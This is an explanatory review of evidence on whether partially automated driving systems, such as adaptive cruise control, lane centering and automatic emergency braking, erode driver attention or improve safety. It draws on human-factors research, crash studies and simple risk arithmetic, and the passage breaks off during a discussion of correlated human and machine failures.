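# Evidence that partial automation can preserve attention and improve safety

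## What partial automation is and how its safety is measured

Partial automation performs part of a task while a person remains responsible for all of it. Airline pilots have worked this way for decades. The most common example today is a car that steers and holds its speed on a motorway while the driver watches. In China, 70.5% of new cars in 2026 had such a system, according to government figures in the newspaper Legal Daily (法治日报, *当汽车越来越智能，谁为方向盘上的风险买单*, 2026). In the United States, more than half of new vehicle series offered one in 2023, according to *Convenience or safety system* (Cicchino, 2024), a crash study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body.

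Many researchers think partial automation is more dangerous than either manual driving or full automation. In *The Human Side of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Don Norman (2014) argued that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there". He saw no particular problem with cars that have no automation or are fully automated. A driver who sees the system work correctly for hundreds of hours comes to expect it and stops watching closely. When it fails, the driver has one or two seconds to notice, work out what is wrong and act.

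On this account, risk rises and then falls as automation increases. This combines two claims. The first is that partial automation is riskier than full automation, which could be true simply because good driverless cars are very safe. The second is that partial automation is riskier than ordinary driving, so a driver who switches it on is less safe. Most of the dispute is about the second claim.

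*Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* (Carscoops, October 2026) summarised a New York Times article in which experts warned that supervised systems can become more dangerous as they improve, because of what they call automation complacency. *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that 30% of the more than 1,000 transport specialists surveyed named misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading cause of safety problems. The brake maker Brembo paid for the survey, which measured opinion rather than crashes.

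### The driving levels

The standard vocabulary comes from SAE, an engineering standards body, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out six levels. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), restates them in plainer words in *Levels of Automation*. The two right-hand columns below draw on NHTSA's version.

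| Level | SAE's name | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Warns, or steps in for a moment | Drives and monitors |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Continuously controls either speed or steering | Drives and monitors |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Continuously controls both speed and steering | Drives and monitors |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Does all the driving, under some conditions | Takes over on request |
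| 4 | High Driving Automation | Does all the driving, within a limited area | Rides |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Does all the driving, everywhere | Rides |

At Level 2, the level most relevant here, the system steers, accelerates and brakes for as long as it is on. The driver does everything else, supervises the system throughout, decides whether it is appropriate to use, and takes over the whole task immediately when necessary. According to SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), drivers are driving whenever these features are on, even if their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering.

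Under SAE's standard, a level belongs to the feature running at a given moment, not to the car, so the same vehicle may be at Level 0 in town and Level 2 on the motorway an hour later. The levels also describe roles, not behaviour. A driver who ignores the road while a system controls the speed still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. "Level 2" therefore refers to what the driver is supposed to do, which can differ widely from what drivers actually do. NPR's *Seniors embrace Tesla automated driving technology despite questions about safety* (2026), for example, describes an 89-year-old owner near Denver who barely touches the wheel or pedals on a steep mountain road.

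### Brief intervention and continuous control

Cars also have another kind of automation, which acts only when something is about to go wrong. *Clearing the Confusion* (2022), by AAA, Consumer Reports, J.D. Power, the National Safety Council, PAVE and SAE, provides the usual definitions and puts the two kinds in separate groups.

Emergency intervention includes automatic emergency braking (AEB), which detects a likely collision ahead, warns the driver and then brakes by itself. It also includes lane keeping assistance, which steers only when the car approaches or crosses a lane line. Some researchers, including Cicchino, call this lane departure prevention.

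Sustained assistance includes adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds the driver's chosen speed and slows to keep a set gap behind the vehicle in front. Lane centering steers continuously to keep the car near the middle of its lane. The two running together make a Level 2 system.

Suppose a driver on a motorway has a car with all four features, and at first leaves the ACC and lane centering off. The driver steers, brakes and watches the traffic as in any car. While the driver is looking at the navigation screen, the cars ahead slow sharply. The AEB sounds a warning, then brakes. Some miles later, the car drifts towards the lane line and the lane keeping assistance steers it back. Both of these features act briefly and leave the driver with the same job as before.

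The driver sets the adaptive cruise control (ACC) to 110 km/h and no longer needs to work the pedals, but still steers, which is Level 1. Then the driver turns on lane centering, and on a quiet road may have no physical work to do for many minutes. The driver must still watch for anything the system cannot handle, such as a stopped vehicle or a closed lane, and take over in time, possibly without a warning from the system.

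In two cases, Chinese courts convicted drivers whose cars killed people while driver assistance was on. *智能辅助驾驶不是自动驾驶* (2026), an article in China's Economic Daily (经济日报), describes a driver who had set assisted cruise to 110 km/h and was looking down at a phone. The car struck and killed a man at 106 km/h, just after he had pulled another driver out of an overturned van. In the other case, a car using navigation assistance killed a man who had stopped with a burst tyre and was setting out a warning triangle. The court found that this Level 2 system could not recognise or avoid a stationary obstacle on the road. Such cases show that the danger is real, but not how common it is or how many crashes the same systems prevent.

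SAE does not count automatic emergency braking (AEB) or lane keeping assistance as driving automation, because a momentary action does not change the driver's role. They are partial automation in the wider sense of systems that do part of a task while a person stays responsible. Whether one counts them makes a large difference to the claim that the middle levels of automation are dangerous. Norman's 2014 talk used an older NHTSA scale that put electronic stability control, which helps a driver regain control of a skidding car, at Level 1, among the levels where "difficulties arise". But Norman's fear was of cars that drive themselves nearly all the time, and in a passage quoted in Experientia's *Don Norman on why “mostly autonomous” cars are dangerous*, he credits stability control and automatic braking with fewer injuries.

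Brand names blur the distinction further. The National Academies' *Evaluating and Delivering Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Education* (2025), a guide for people who teach drivers about these systems, lists the names its researchers found. "Lane Tracing Assist" appears under lane departure warning, lane keeping assistance, lane centering and the full Level 2 combination.

### Counting crashes

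A count of crashes means little without exposure, the amount of driving that produced them. The usual unit is crashes or deaths per 100 million miles. *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026) cites NHTSA's 2024 figures of 39,254 deaths on US roads and 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, or about one death every 84 million miles. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would take about 7,000 years to cover that distance, so a trial with a few hundred cars cannot measure effects on deaths.

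Road type also affects safety comparisons. Cicchino notes that interstate highways carried 26% of the miles Americans drove in 2021 but had only 10% of the crashes, so their crash rate per mile was about a third of the rate elsewhere. If drivers used a system only on interstates, it would appear to cut crashes by about two thirds compared with driving on all other roads, even if it did nothing.

To compare two groups of cars, researchers divide one crash rate by the other:

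rate ratio = (crashes ÷ miles in group A) ÷ (crashes ÷ miles in group B)

Cicchino compared Nissan Rogues with and without automatic emergency braking (AEB) on motorway-type roads, counting crashes in which the Rogue ran into the vehicle ahead. The rate ratio was 0.51, where 1 means no difference, so Rogues with AEB had 49% fewer such crashes per mile. Cicchino adjusted for state, model year and the driver's age and gender, since buyers who pay for extra features may differ from those who do not.

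That figure would vary by chance from sample to sample, and a confidence interval shows by how much. For AEB the 95% interval ran from 0.36 to 0.71. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio. This interval lies wholly below 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Cicchino also compared Rogues that had ACC and AEB with Rogues that had AEB alone, and found a ratio of 0.90, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.18. That result is compatible with ACC cutting these crashes by 31%, raising them by 18%, or having no effect. The data therefore don't show whether ACC makes a difference, though people often report such findings as showing that it makes none. The interval also accounts only for chance. If the cars with AEB had better headlights or more careful owners, a larger sample would not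 remove the resulting error.

Researchers who have no mileage figures may use insurance claims per year of cover, or estimate exposure from crashes that a feature could not have influenced. The second method is called quasi-induced exposure.

Because crashes are rare, researchers also count surrogate measures, which are far more frequent events that probably go along with crash risk, such as hard braking or a long glance away from the road. Many of these come from naturalistic driving studies, in which cameras and sensors record people on their everyday trips. In one such study of Cadillac drivers, which Cicchino cites, hard braking was more likely when people drove by hand or with ACC than when General Motors' Level 2 system, Super Cruise, was on in similar conditions. Unlike most police reports, these recordings show whether the system was running and what the driver was doing. However,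 a change in a surrogate measure does not necessarily mean a change in crash risk. Less hard braking might mean fewer dangerous situations, or it might mean that drivers did not notice situations that called for braking.

### Having a system and using it

Most crash studies record only whether a car had a feature when it left the factory, not whether the driver was using it. For AEB, that is a tolerable approximation of use because most drivers leave it on, as IIHS (2024) points out in its account of Cicchino's work. It is a worse approximation for lane keeping assistance, which only about half of drivers keep on.

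Whether a vehicle has a Level 2 system can be a very poor guide to how much the driver uses it. Drivers never used Super Cruise in 28% of the vehicles that had it. Among the vehicles in which they did, nearly half had it on for less than 10% of the distance they travelled on roads that allowed it. In a trial of Volvo's Pilot Assist, individual drivers used the system for between 0.2% and 65% of their motorway miles.

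A little arithmetic shows what this does to the results. Let *u* be the share of a car's expected crashes that would fall in driving with the system on, and let *r* be the factor by which the system multiplies the crash rate during that driving. The rate ratio between equipped and unequipped cars is then

1 − *u* + *u* × *r*

If *u* is 10%, a system that halves the crash rate while it is on (*r* = 0.5) will give equipped cars a ratio of 0.95, and one that doubles the rate will give them a ratio of 1.10. Both figures fall well within the interval Cicchino found for ACC, so a comparison of equipped with unequipped cars might not detect either effect.

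Comparing driving with the system on to driving with it off avoids this dilution but introduces a different bias. Drivers tend to switch the system on in easy conditions, which leaves the harder stretches for manual driving. Cicchino notes that people use these systems less on sharper curves, where cars are also more likely to run off the road.

### Attention and safety

The claim that partial automation makes drivers complacent is about attention, while the claim that it is dangerous is about crashes. A fall in attention does not prove a rise in crash risk, because either can happen without the other.

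The Irish Times' *The very human problem with not-quite-self-driving cars* (2024), a reprinted Financial Times column, describes a test-track study of Volvo Cars employees run by Mikael Ljung Aust, a driver-behaviour specialist at the company. Alerts kept the employees' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but almost 30% of them still let the car drive straight into an object. These drivers said afterwards that they had seen it coming but had trusted the car to deal with it, until it was too late. They would have counted as attentive if judged only by a camera tracking their eyes. Some researchers therefore prefer to judge attention by whether the driver responds in time, which they call functional vigilance.

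Several studies that Cicchino cites found that drivers look away from the road more often, and for longer, when a Level 2 system is on. Others found that ACC is associated with longer gaps to the car ahead and less tailgating. At 110 km/h, lengthening the gap from 1.2 to 2 seconds adds about 24 metres. Measuring glances alone cannot show whether that extra distance makes up for the longer glances.

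People interpret this evidence in three ways. The first view is that people cannot supervise a reliable machine for long, so drivers who only supervise will eventually be unready to take over, and the better the system, the less ready they will be. The second is that the amount of automation matters less than whether the person or the machine is the backup, because automation adds protection when it monitors a person's driving, but people are poor at monitoring a machine that drives. The third is that drivers learn their systems' weaknesses and adjust how they use them, and that the machine's steady control already prevents more harm than wandering attention causes. These views differ on whether attention must fail once a machine takes over the routine work, and whether any loss of attention outweighs the machine's contribution to safety.

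## The view that partial automation is dangerous in general

Concern about people who supervise machines is much older than cars that steer themselves. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, made the classic argument about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She noticed that designers often automate because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave that operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong. Bainbridge thought people do both jobs badly and that automation makes them worse at taking over.

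### Why people make poor supervisors

The argument starts from the limits of attention. Bainbridge cited N. H. Mackworth's laboratory studies of vigilance and wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. She concluded that monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible", so an automatic alarm has to do it, but then someone must notice if the alarm stops working.

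Reliability makes this worse, because operators stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. One traditional remedy is to make them keep a log, but, as Bainbridge pointed out, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Supervisors stay busy and suspicious when a machine often goes wrong, but hours of reliable operation give them evidence that watching is unnecessary. The argument therefore applies to partial automation in general, not just to bad systems. If it is right, engineers cannot solve the problem by improving the machine, unless they make it good enough to need no supervisor.

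Meanwhile the supervisor's skills decline, especially the fine judgement of how much to adjust a control and when. After months of monitoring, an experienced operator may overcorrect like a novice and make the process oscillate around its target. The supervisor also knows less about the immediate situation. Someone in manual control keeps a running set of predictions and decisions about the process, which takes time to build up. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

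Later researchers called this knowledge situation awareness, and called its loss the out-of-the-loop problem. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that supplies decisions, and then made the program fail. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of awareness mainly to a shift from active to passive processing, meaning that people take in less when they follow decisions than when they make them. If so, a supervisor could watch the right display the whole time and still be unprepared to take over, and forcing drivers to keep their eyes on the road would solve only part of the problem.

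Machines tend to hand back control when conditions are abnormal, which is when the task is hardest. Bainbridge, who called the resulting job "very boring but very responsible", argued that an operator taking over needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but is likely to have less skill and a heavier workload.

In *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving* (2016), Stephen Casner, Edwin Hutchins and Norman applied the argument to cars, holding that drivers, like other supervisors, cannot stay vigilant for long periods. Introducing the article on his website, Norman wrote that creating "most-automated vehicles" brings major challenges.

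The argument that partial automation is dangerous looks stronger for cars than for power stations because drivers have less time to take over. Bainbridge accepted manual takeover where operators could leave the process alone for several minutes while they worked out what was happening. She wanted a reliable automatic response for failures that develop within seconds. If engineers could not provide one, and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. A driver at 110 km/h covers about 30 metres every second and may have only one or two seconds to act.

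Other parts of the argument apply less well to driving. A busy motorway gives a driver more to watch than a display on which very little happens. Most drivers also still steer and brake for themselves on other roads, so their skills should fade more slowly than those of an operator who only monitors.

### The lumberjack effect

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, to see whether more automation leaves people worse off when it fails. They called the expected pattern the lumberjack effect. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, explains that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. A higher degree of automation (DOA) should improve performance and reduce workload while the machine works, but do more damage when it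 fails.

The researchers found 18 suitable experiments. Each compared at least two degrees of automation, and most measured either how people performed after an unexpected failure or how aware they were of the situation beforehand. To compare different systems on one scale, the researchers divided any task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system counted as more automated if it reached a later stage or did more of the work within a stage. Manual work got rank 0, the least automated system rank 1, and so on.

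They then ranked the results of each experiment in the same way, giving tied ranks where the original study found no statistically significant difference. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is +1 if more automation always went with a better result, −1 if it always went with a worse one, and 0 if there was no pattern.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau | One-tailed p-value |
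|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The benefit in routine work is clear, but the costs are less certain. Five of the nine experiments on failure found worse performance with more automation. Of the eleven on situation awareness, five found that it decreased with more automation, four found no effect, and two found that it improved. A p-value of 0.049 only just meets the usual threshold of 0.05, even with a one-tailed test, which looks only for an effect in the predicted direction.

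The pattern was much stronger in six experiments comparing systems that help a person understand the situation with systems that choose the action for them. In those experiments, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, although the second figure appears to come from only two of the six. A Level 2 car is well into the second category, since it chooses how much to steer and brake and then does it.

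This supports the general view, with limits. Ranks show the direction of an effect but not its size, so we cannot tell from the meta-analysis whether people reacted a tenth of a second later or missed the failure. Most participants were students, and only three experiments used experts.

The lumberjack effect implies that each further step of automation makes failures harder to handle, so it does not by itself make the middle levels the worst. Some researchers have proposed intermediate automation as a remedy. Endsley and David Kaber discussed it in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) as a way to keep operators involved. The meta-analysis found no middle level without costs, but it supported leaving people some part in choosing and carrying out actions. The lumberjack effect leads to Norman's claim that the danger peaks just below full automation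 only if one also assumes that a fully automated machine never needs a person to take over.

### The dispute over professional operators

Greg Jamieson and Skraaning, who study control rooms, doubted in 2018 that findings from simple laboratory tasks carry over to complex workplaces. They agreed with the sociologist Charles Perrow that simple and complex technological systems are fundamentally different. On that view, a rule that holds for students who have just learned a computer task may not hold for a trained crew running a reactor.

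Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested for the lumberjack effect with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. Eight crews worked through test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system, by hand and with a computerised procedure system set to three degrees of automation. In every scenario, a relief valve failed to close. More automation did not make the crews handle the fault worse, and it had no detectable effect on their workload. Their situation awareness improved, which is the reverse of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

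Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, mainly because the failure was in a valve and not in the procedure system. An aid that still works might well help a crew manage a fault elsewhere in the plant. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures. They thought eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference. They also criticised the awareness questionnaire because operators had to say which plant readings were important, not what the readings were. An operator may know that a valve's state matters without knowing whether it is open. The crews' own ratings suggested that they felt further out of the loop as automation increased, and Wickens and colleagues thought this deserved more weight.

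Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion in their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020). To address the objection about sample size, they added comparable data from two more scenarios and again found no significant effect on response time or task performance (p = 0.78 and 0.70). They gave the crews' ratings less weight, since people may rate a tool badly because it is new to them.

The extra data weaken the complaint about sample size. The objection about the valve matters less for driving than it might seem. When a Level 2 car fails to brake for a stopped vehicle, the cause is often a situation the system cannot handle rather than a broken part, much as the procedure system could not handle the stuck valve.

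The procedure system, though, could not go on to the next step, which presumably alerted the crew, whereas a car may carry on at full speed with no warning. Bainbridge had recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously", and the control-room system came closer to that than many cars do. The crews also met a stuck valve in every scenario, so after the first they had some idea of what to expect.

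The experiment therefore counts against the claim that more automation always makes people worse at handling trouble. It is weaker evidence about a driver who is alone, has no special training and has two seconds to act. Even within the nuclear industry, the results conflict. Qing Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures and found that the most automated procedures improved performance and reduced mental workload but lowered situation awareness.

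### What the view predicts on the road

If the general view is right, drivers using a Level 2 system should respond later than manual drivers, or not at all, to events the system cannot handle. The gap should widen as they gain experience with a system that rarely fails. More glances away from the road would be consistent with this prediction but would not confirm it, and Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on such glances as mixed.

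The view also predicts no net fall in crashes, and in its stronger form a rise. This does not follow from poor attention alone. Let *f* be the number of times per mile that a system needs its driver to step in to prevent a crash, and *m* the share of those occasions that the driver misses. The resulting crashes per mile are

*f* × *m*

Suppose a system needs the driver to intervene once every 100 miles, and the driver fails to do so one time in 100,000. That gives one crash every 10 million miles. If engineers improve the system so that it needs intervention only once every 10,000 miles, the driver would have to become 100 times as likely to miss each one, at one in 1,000, before the crash rate returned to its old level. A better system can therefore make its driver much less attentive and still be safer. Improvement makes driving more dangerous only if inattention grows faster than failures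 decline, and none of the laboratory experiments measured whether it does. The crashes from missed interventions must also at least equal the crashes that the system prevents by staying in its lane and keeping its distance.

Finally, if the view is right, better design should help little. Bainbridge considered several remedies and found problems with most of them. Operators will not watch a display of target values if the computer almost never fails. Making the computer fail more often, to keep people alert, would destroy their trust in it. Too many warning lights confuse people. But she was less fatalistic than some who cite her. She recommended well-designed alarms, practice on simulators and, where possible, a short period of hands-on control in every shift. She thought that solving the problem might take more ingenuity than automating the plant. The strict version of the view rules out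 such solutions. It would be hard to defend if two Level 2 systems that failed equally often, but alerted and involved their drivers differently, had very different rates of missed responses.

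## The view that it depends on whether the human or the machine is the backup

On this view, partial automation is dangerous when the person is the backup and protective when the machine is. Bainbridge's argument concerns systems in which the machine does the work and the operator watches for failures. With automatic emergency braking (AEB), the driver does the work and the machine steps in if the driver fails. A long, uneventful drive doesn't impair a radar's ability to detect a stopped lorry, so evidence that people are poor at supervising machines has little bearing on systems like AEB.

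### Control and monitoring

Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, drew this distinction for airline cockpits three years before Bainbridge's paper. When a machine takes over control, for example by holding an altitude, the pilot has to monitor it. A machine can also take over monitoring and check the pilot's flying, for example by tracking how fast the aircraft is descending. A cockpit can have a great deal of either kind of automation with little of the other. Wiener and Curry associated automated control with boredom, complacency and loss of skill, and manual control with fatigue and a heavy workload.

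One of their examples is the crash of an Eastern Airlines jet near Miami in December 1972. The autopilot was flying the aircraft at 2,000 feet while the crew tried to find out why a landing gear light had not come on. The autopilot disengaged, and the aircraft spiralled slowly into the ground. The crew were the backup, but they were preoccupied with the light and did not notice that the aircraft had left its altitude. An altitude alert chimed, and nobody responded. A machine that only warns still depends on a person to act, which makes it a weaker backup than one that can brake or steer.

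The best-known framework for describing automation does not distinguish between a human backup and a machine backup. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, divided a task into the four stages that the lumberjack meta-analysis later used. They rated how far a machine automates each stage, using a ten-point scale for decisions. At 1 the computer offers no help. At 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto, and at 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. They wanted designers to choose a level for each stage by considering first its effect on the person's workload, awareness, complacency and skill, and then the machine's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes.

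AEB and lane centering both rank high on that scale, since each chooses an action and carries it out without the driver's approval. But AEB acts briefly, after the driver has failed to act, while lane centering acts continuously. The three researchers thought a high level of automation was justified in emergencies where an operator could not respond in time, and gave the example of a nuclear reactor that shuts itself down. In a later reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with the broader criticism that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

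### Guardian and Chauffeur

Toyota organised its research on automated driving around the same distinction. In a speech reproduced in Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2017 CES* (2017), Pratt described two systems. Chauffeur drives the whole time it is on. Guardian leaves the driver in control, hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, and makes a brief correction when it anticipates a crash. Pratt called anti-lock brakes, stability control and AEB early forms of Guardian.

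Pratt put everything from Level 2 to Level 5 under Chauffeur, so a car with lane centering and adaptive cruise control (ACC) was in the same category as a driverless taxi. Two years later, in Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2019 CES* (2019), the name covered only Levels 4 and 5. In Mobility Engineering's *As Early Autonomy Questions Roil the Industry, Toyota Hews to Driver-Enhancement Philosophy*, Ryan Eustice, who led the institute's work on automated driving, said that Guardian "doesn't really map onto the SAE definition", because the levels describe how far a system relieves the driver of the task.

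Pratt shared Bainbridge's and Norman's worry that people come to over-trust a system that rarely hands back control. Guardian avoids planned handovers because the driver never stops driving. James Kuffner, the institute's chief technology officer, said in Autoblog's *Toyota wants autonomous 'guardian angel' to help drivers* (2016) that a perfect Guardian might never act if the driver were also perfect.

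According to Pratt, the perception and planning software in the two systems was basically the same. That makes the comparison unusually clean, because only the software's role changes. But Toyota was promoting its own product, and its evidence consisted of simulations and test-track demonstrations. In one, engineers recreated a real three-car crash on Interstate 80 in California and found that Guardian's best option was to accelerate out of the way. This shows that a machine could avoid a particular crash, but not how drivers would behave after a year with such a machine as their backup.

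### The arithmetic of the two roles

Let *h* be the number of hazards a car meets per million miles, meaning situations that will end in a crash unless someone acts, and let *p* be the share that the driver misses. Manual driving then produces *h* × *p* harms. If a machine backs up the driver and catches a share *c* of the driver's misses, the harms fall to

*h* × *p* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose a driver meets 100 hazards per million miles and misses 1% of them, which results in one harm. A machine that catches half of those misses reduces this to 0.5. The machine could make the driver more careless, but the driver's miss rate would have to double to 2% to cancel the gain.

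Now let the machine drive and the person supervise. The harms are

*f* × *q*

where *f* is the number of times per million miles that the machine fails, including any hazards it creates, and *q* is the share of those failures that the person misses. This is the earlier product for missed interventions, with *q* in place of *m*. The arrangement is safer than manual driving only if *f* × *q* is less than *h* × *p*. If the machine fails 10 times per million miles, the supervisor can miss up to 10% of its failures, ten times the share of hazards that the driver missed in manual driving, before the advantage disappears.

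| Arrangement | Calculation | Harms per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Person drives alone | 100 × 1% | 1 |
| Person drives, machine catches half the misses | 100 × 1% × 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Machine drives, person misses 5% of its failures | 10 × 5% | 0.5 |
| Machine drives, person misses 20% of its failures | 10 × 20% | 2 |

Being the backup does not in itself make a person dangerous, as an invented example shows. Suppose a driver misses 1 of 100 hazards, and a machine can handle 90 of the 100 and creates none of its own. As a Guardian, the machine catches 90% of the driver's misses, assuming it is as good at those hazards as at the rest, and leaves 0.1 harms. As a Chauffeur, it fails 10 times. If its supervisor were as alert as an ordinary driver and missed 1% of those failures, the result would also be 0.1 harms. In both arrangements a crash happens only when person and machine both miss, so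 the order makes no difference. The case for Guardian therefore depends entirely on people supervising worse than they drive. If the supervisor misses 20% of the failures, Chauffeur produces 2 harms, twenty times as many as Guardian with the same software.

In these terms, the general view is that *q* rises faster than *f* falls. Wiener and Curry suspected something like this at intermediate levels of reliability. They thought these levels could be "quite insidious" because operators get the impression that the system is highly reliable and may be unable to handle a failure. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, made a similar argument about the safety drivers who supervise prototypes, whose job gets harder as the prototype matures. They thought their approach could also apply to advanced cars sold to the public.

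Suppose that *f* falls from 100 to 10 to 1 as a system improves, while *q* rises from 1% to 20% to 50%. The harms go from 1 to 2 and then to 0.5, which is the hump in Norman's account. The hump has to end because nobody can miss more than 100% of the failures. In this example, a machine that fails less than once per million miles is safer than manual driving even if its supervisor is asleep. The general view can therefore be true of some range of reliability but not of every improvement, and the dispute about present-day cars is partly about whether they fall within that range.

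A backup can also do a lot of good without being very reliable. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) compares the standards for two kinds of safety-critical software. Software that continuously controls an airliner has to keep catastrophic failures to about one in a billion hours, or roughly 114,000 years of flight. The software that shuts down Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor had a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, and the regulator eventually accepted one in 1,000. If it were needed once a year, even the looser standard would mean one failure in a thousand years. In cars, automatic emergency braking (AEB) that misses half of what it should catch still halves the harm. A machine that drove the car and mishandled half the hazards would fail 50 times per million miles, and its supervisor would have to catch at least 98% of those failures.

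### How a backup can lose its advantage

A driver with a good backup may take less care, so *p* may change. Wiener and Curry asked when operators start to rely on warning systems as primary devices instead of backups. A driver who follows the car ahead closely because he expects the AEB to brake in time has started to use it as a primary device, without changing any setting.

There is some evidence of this for warnings. McCombs School of Business' *Driving Assistance Systems Could Backfire* reports that lane departure and forward collision warnings were associated with 5.65% more hard braking and 5.34% more speeding, and that speeding increased as drivers got used to the systems. *Adverse Behavioral Adaptation to Adaptive Forward Collision Warning Systems* (Reinmueller, Kiesel and Steinhauser, 2020) used a driving simulator to test warnings whose timing changed with how distracted the driver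 was. Drivers controlled their speed and distance less well with these warnings, and did more of a secondary task when the system gave them feedback.

Increases of 5% or 6% are much smaller than a doubling. They are also surrogate measures, and a 5% rise in speeding could mean more or less than a 5% rise in missed hazards. Crash data avoid this problem, because any comparison of cars with and without AEB already includes whatever carelessness the system causes. University of Melbourne's *Driver assist technology saves lives* cites a 50% fall in rear-end collisions in the United States, a figure that already reflects how drivers adapted over the period the data cover.

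A backup may also act when nothing is wrong. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed choosing between a person and a machine by expected value, which means weighting both misses and false alarms by their probability and their cost. The first formula above leaves out false alarms. With *g* for the harms caused by interventions that nobody needed, it becomes

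*h* × *p* × (1 − *c*) + *g*

If the AEB in the example brakes for no reason 10 times per million miles, and the car behind runs into it one time in 100, *g* is 0.1 and the total rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The backup is still worthwhile. But emergencies are much rarer than ordinary driving, so the backup has many more chances to do harm than good, and even a small tendency to act wrongly matters.

In aviation that tendency has killed people. Wiener and Curry describe a Swift Aire Lines flight that left Los Angeles in 1979 with an automatic feathering device. When an engine loses power, the device turns the propeller blades edge-on to the air, partly to keep the crew from shutting down the wrong engine. A broken hydraulic hose made it feather the propeller of a healthy engine. The crew then shut down the other engine, and the aircraft ditched in the Pacific, where some of those aboard died. False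 sensor readings played a similar part in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Such systems are meant to back up a person, but when they act wrongly the person becomes the backup, with no warning and very little time.

### Lane centering and speed limiters

Some systems are hard to classify. Lane centering, for example, often requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, which makes them look like they are steering. One test is what happens if the driver does nothing for ten seconds. A car with only lane keeping assistance drifts towards a line, while a car with lane centering keeps following the lane. With lane centering, the machine does the routine steering and the driver is the backup, even when holding the wheel. The Volvo employees who drove into an object with their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road were backups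 in this sense.

The test gives a less definite answer if the system supplies only part of the steering force, so that the car slowly drifts unless the driver steers too, because neither is simply the backup. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) debates whether sharing the wheel like this is better than passing control back and forth. Toyota's later version of Guardian also blended human and machine control. Pratt compared it to a fighter jet, whose flight computer interprets the pilot's movements and keeps the aircraft within safe limits. The driver would feel in full control most of the time, and the machine would nudge the car back as it neared the edge of what was safe. That still counts as a machine backup if the nudges are rare, but they might be frequent on a narrow, winding road.

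The roles can also differ between parts of the task. With ACC alone, the driver is a backup for braking but not for steering. Steering requires looking at the road, which makes the driver more likely to notice that the car is not slowing down. If the backup view is right, drivers should miss fewer failures with ACC alone than with ACC and lane centering together.

A speed limiter stops the car from going faster than a set speed, unless the driver overrides it. The driver still works the accelerator and chooses any speed below the limit, so the machine is a backup against one specific error. But a driver can also keep the pedal pressed and let the limiter determine the speed, and some will presumably find this restful. The limiter then acts as a crude cruise control, and the driver has to notice when the limit is too fast for a bend or when the car has misread a sign. The hardware is the same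 in both cases, so whether the human or the machine is the backup depends on how people use a system as well as how engineers design it.

### When the person and the machine fail together

Two layers of protection are worth less if the same conditions defeat both. The clearest treatment comes from medicine. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, studied software that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays for a human reader to examine. If the reader and the software examine each film separately, the chance that both overlook a cancer is

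P(machine misses) × P(person misses) + covariance

The covariance is zero if the cases that are hard for the human are no harder than average for the machine. It is positive if the same cases are hard for both, and negative if each tends to do well on the cases where the other does poorly.

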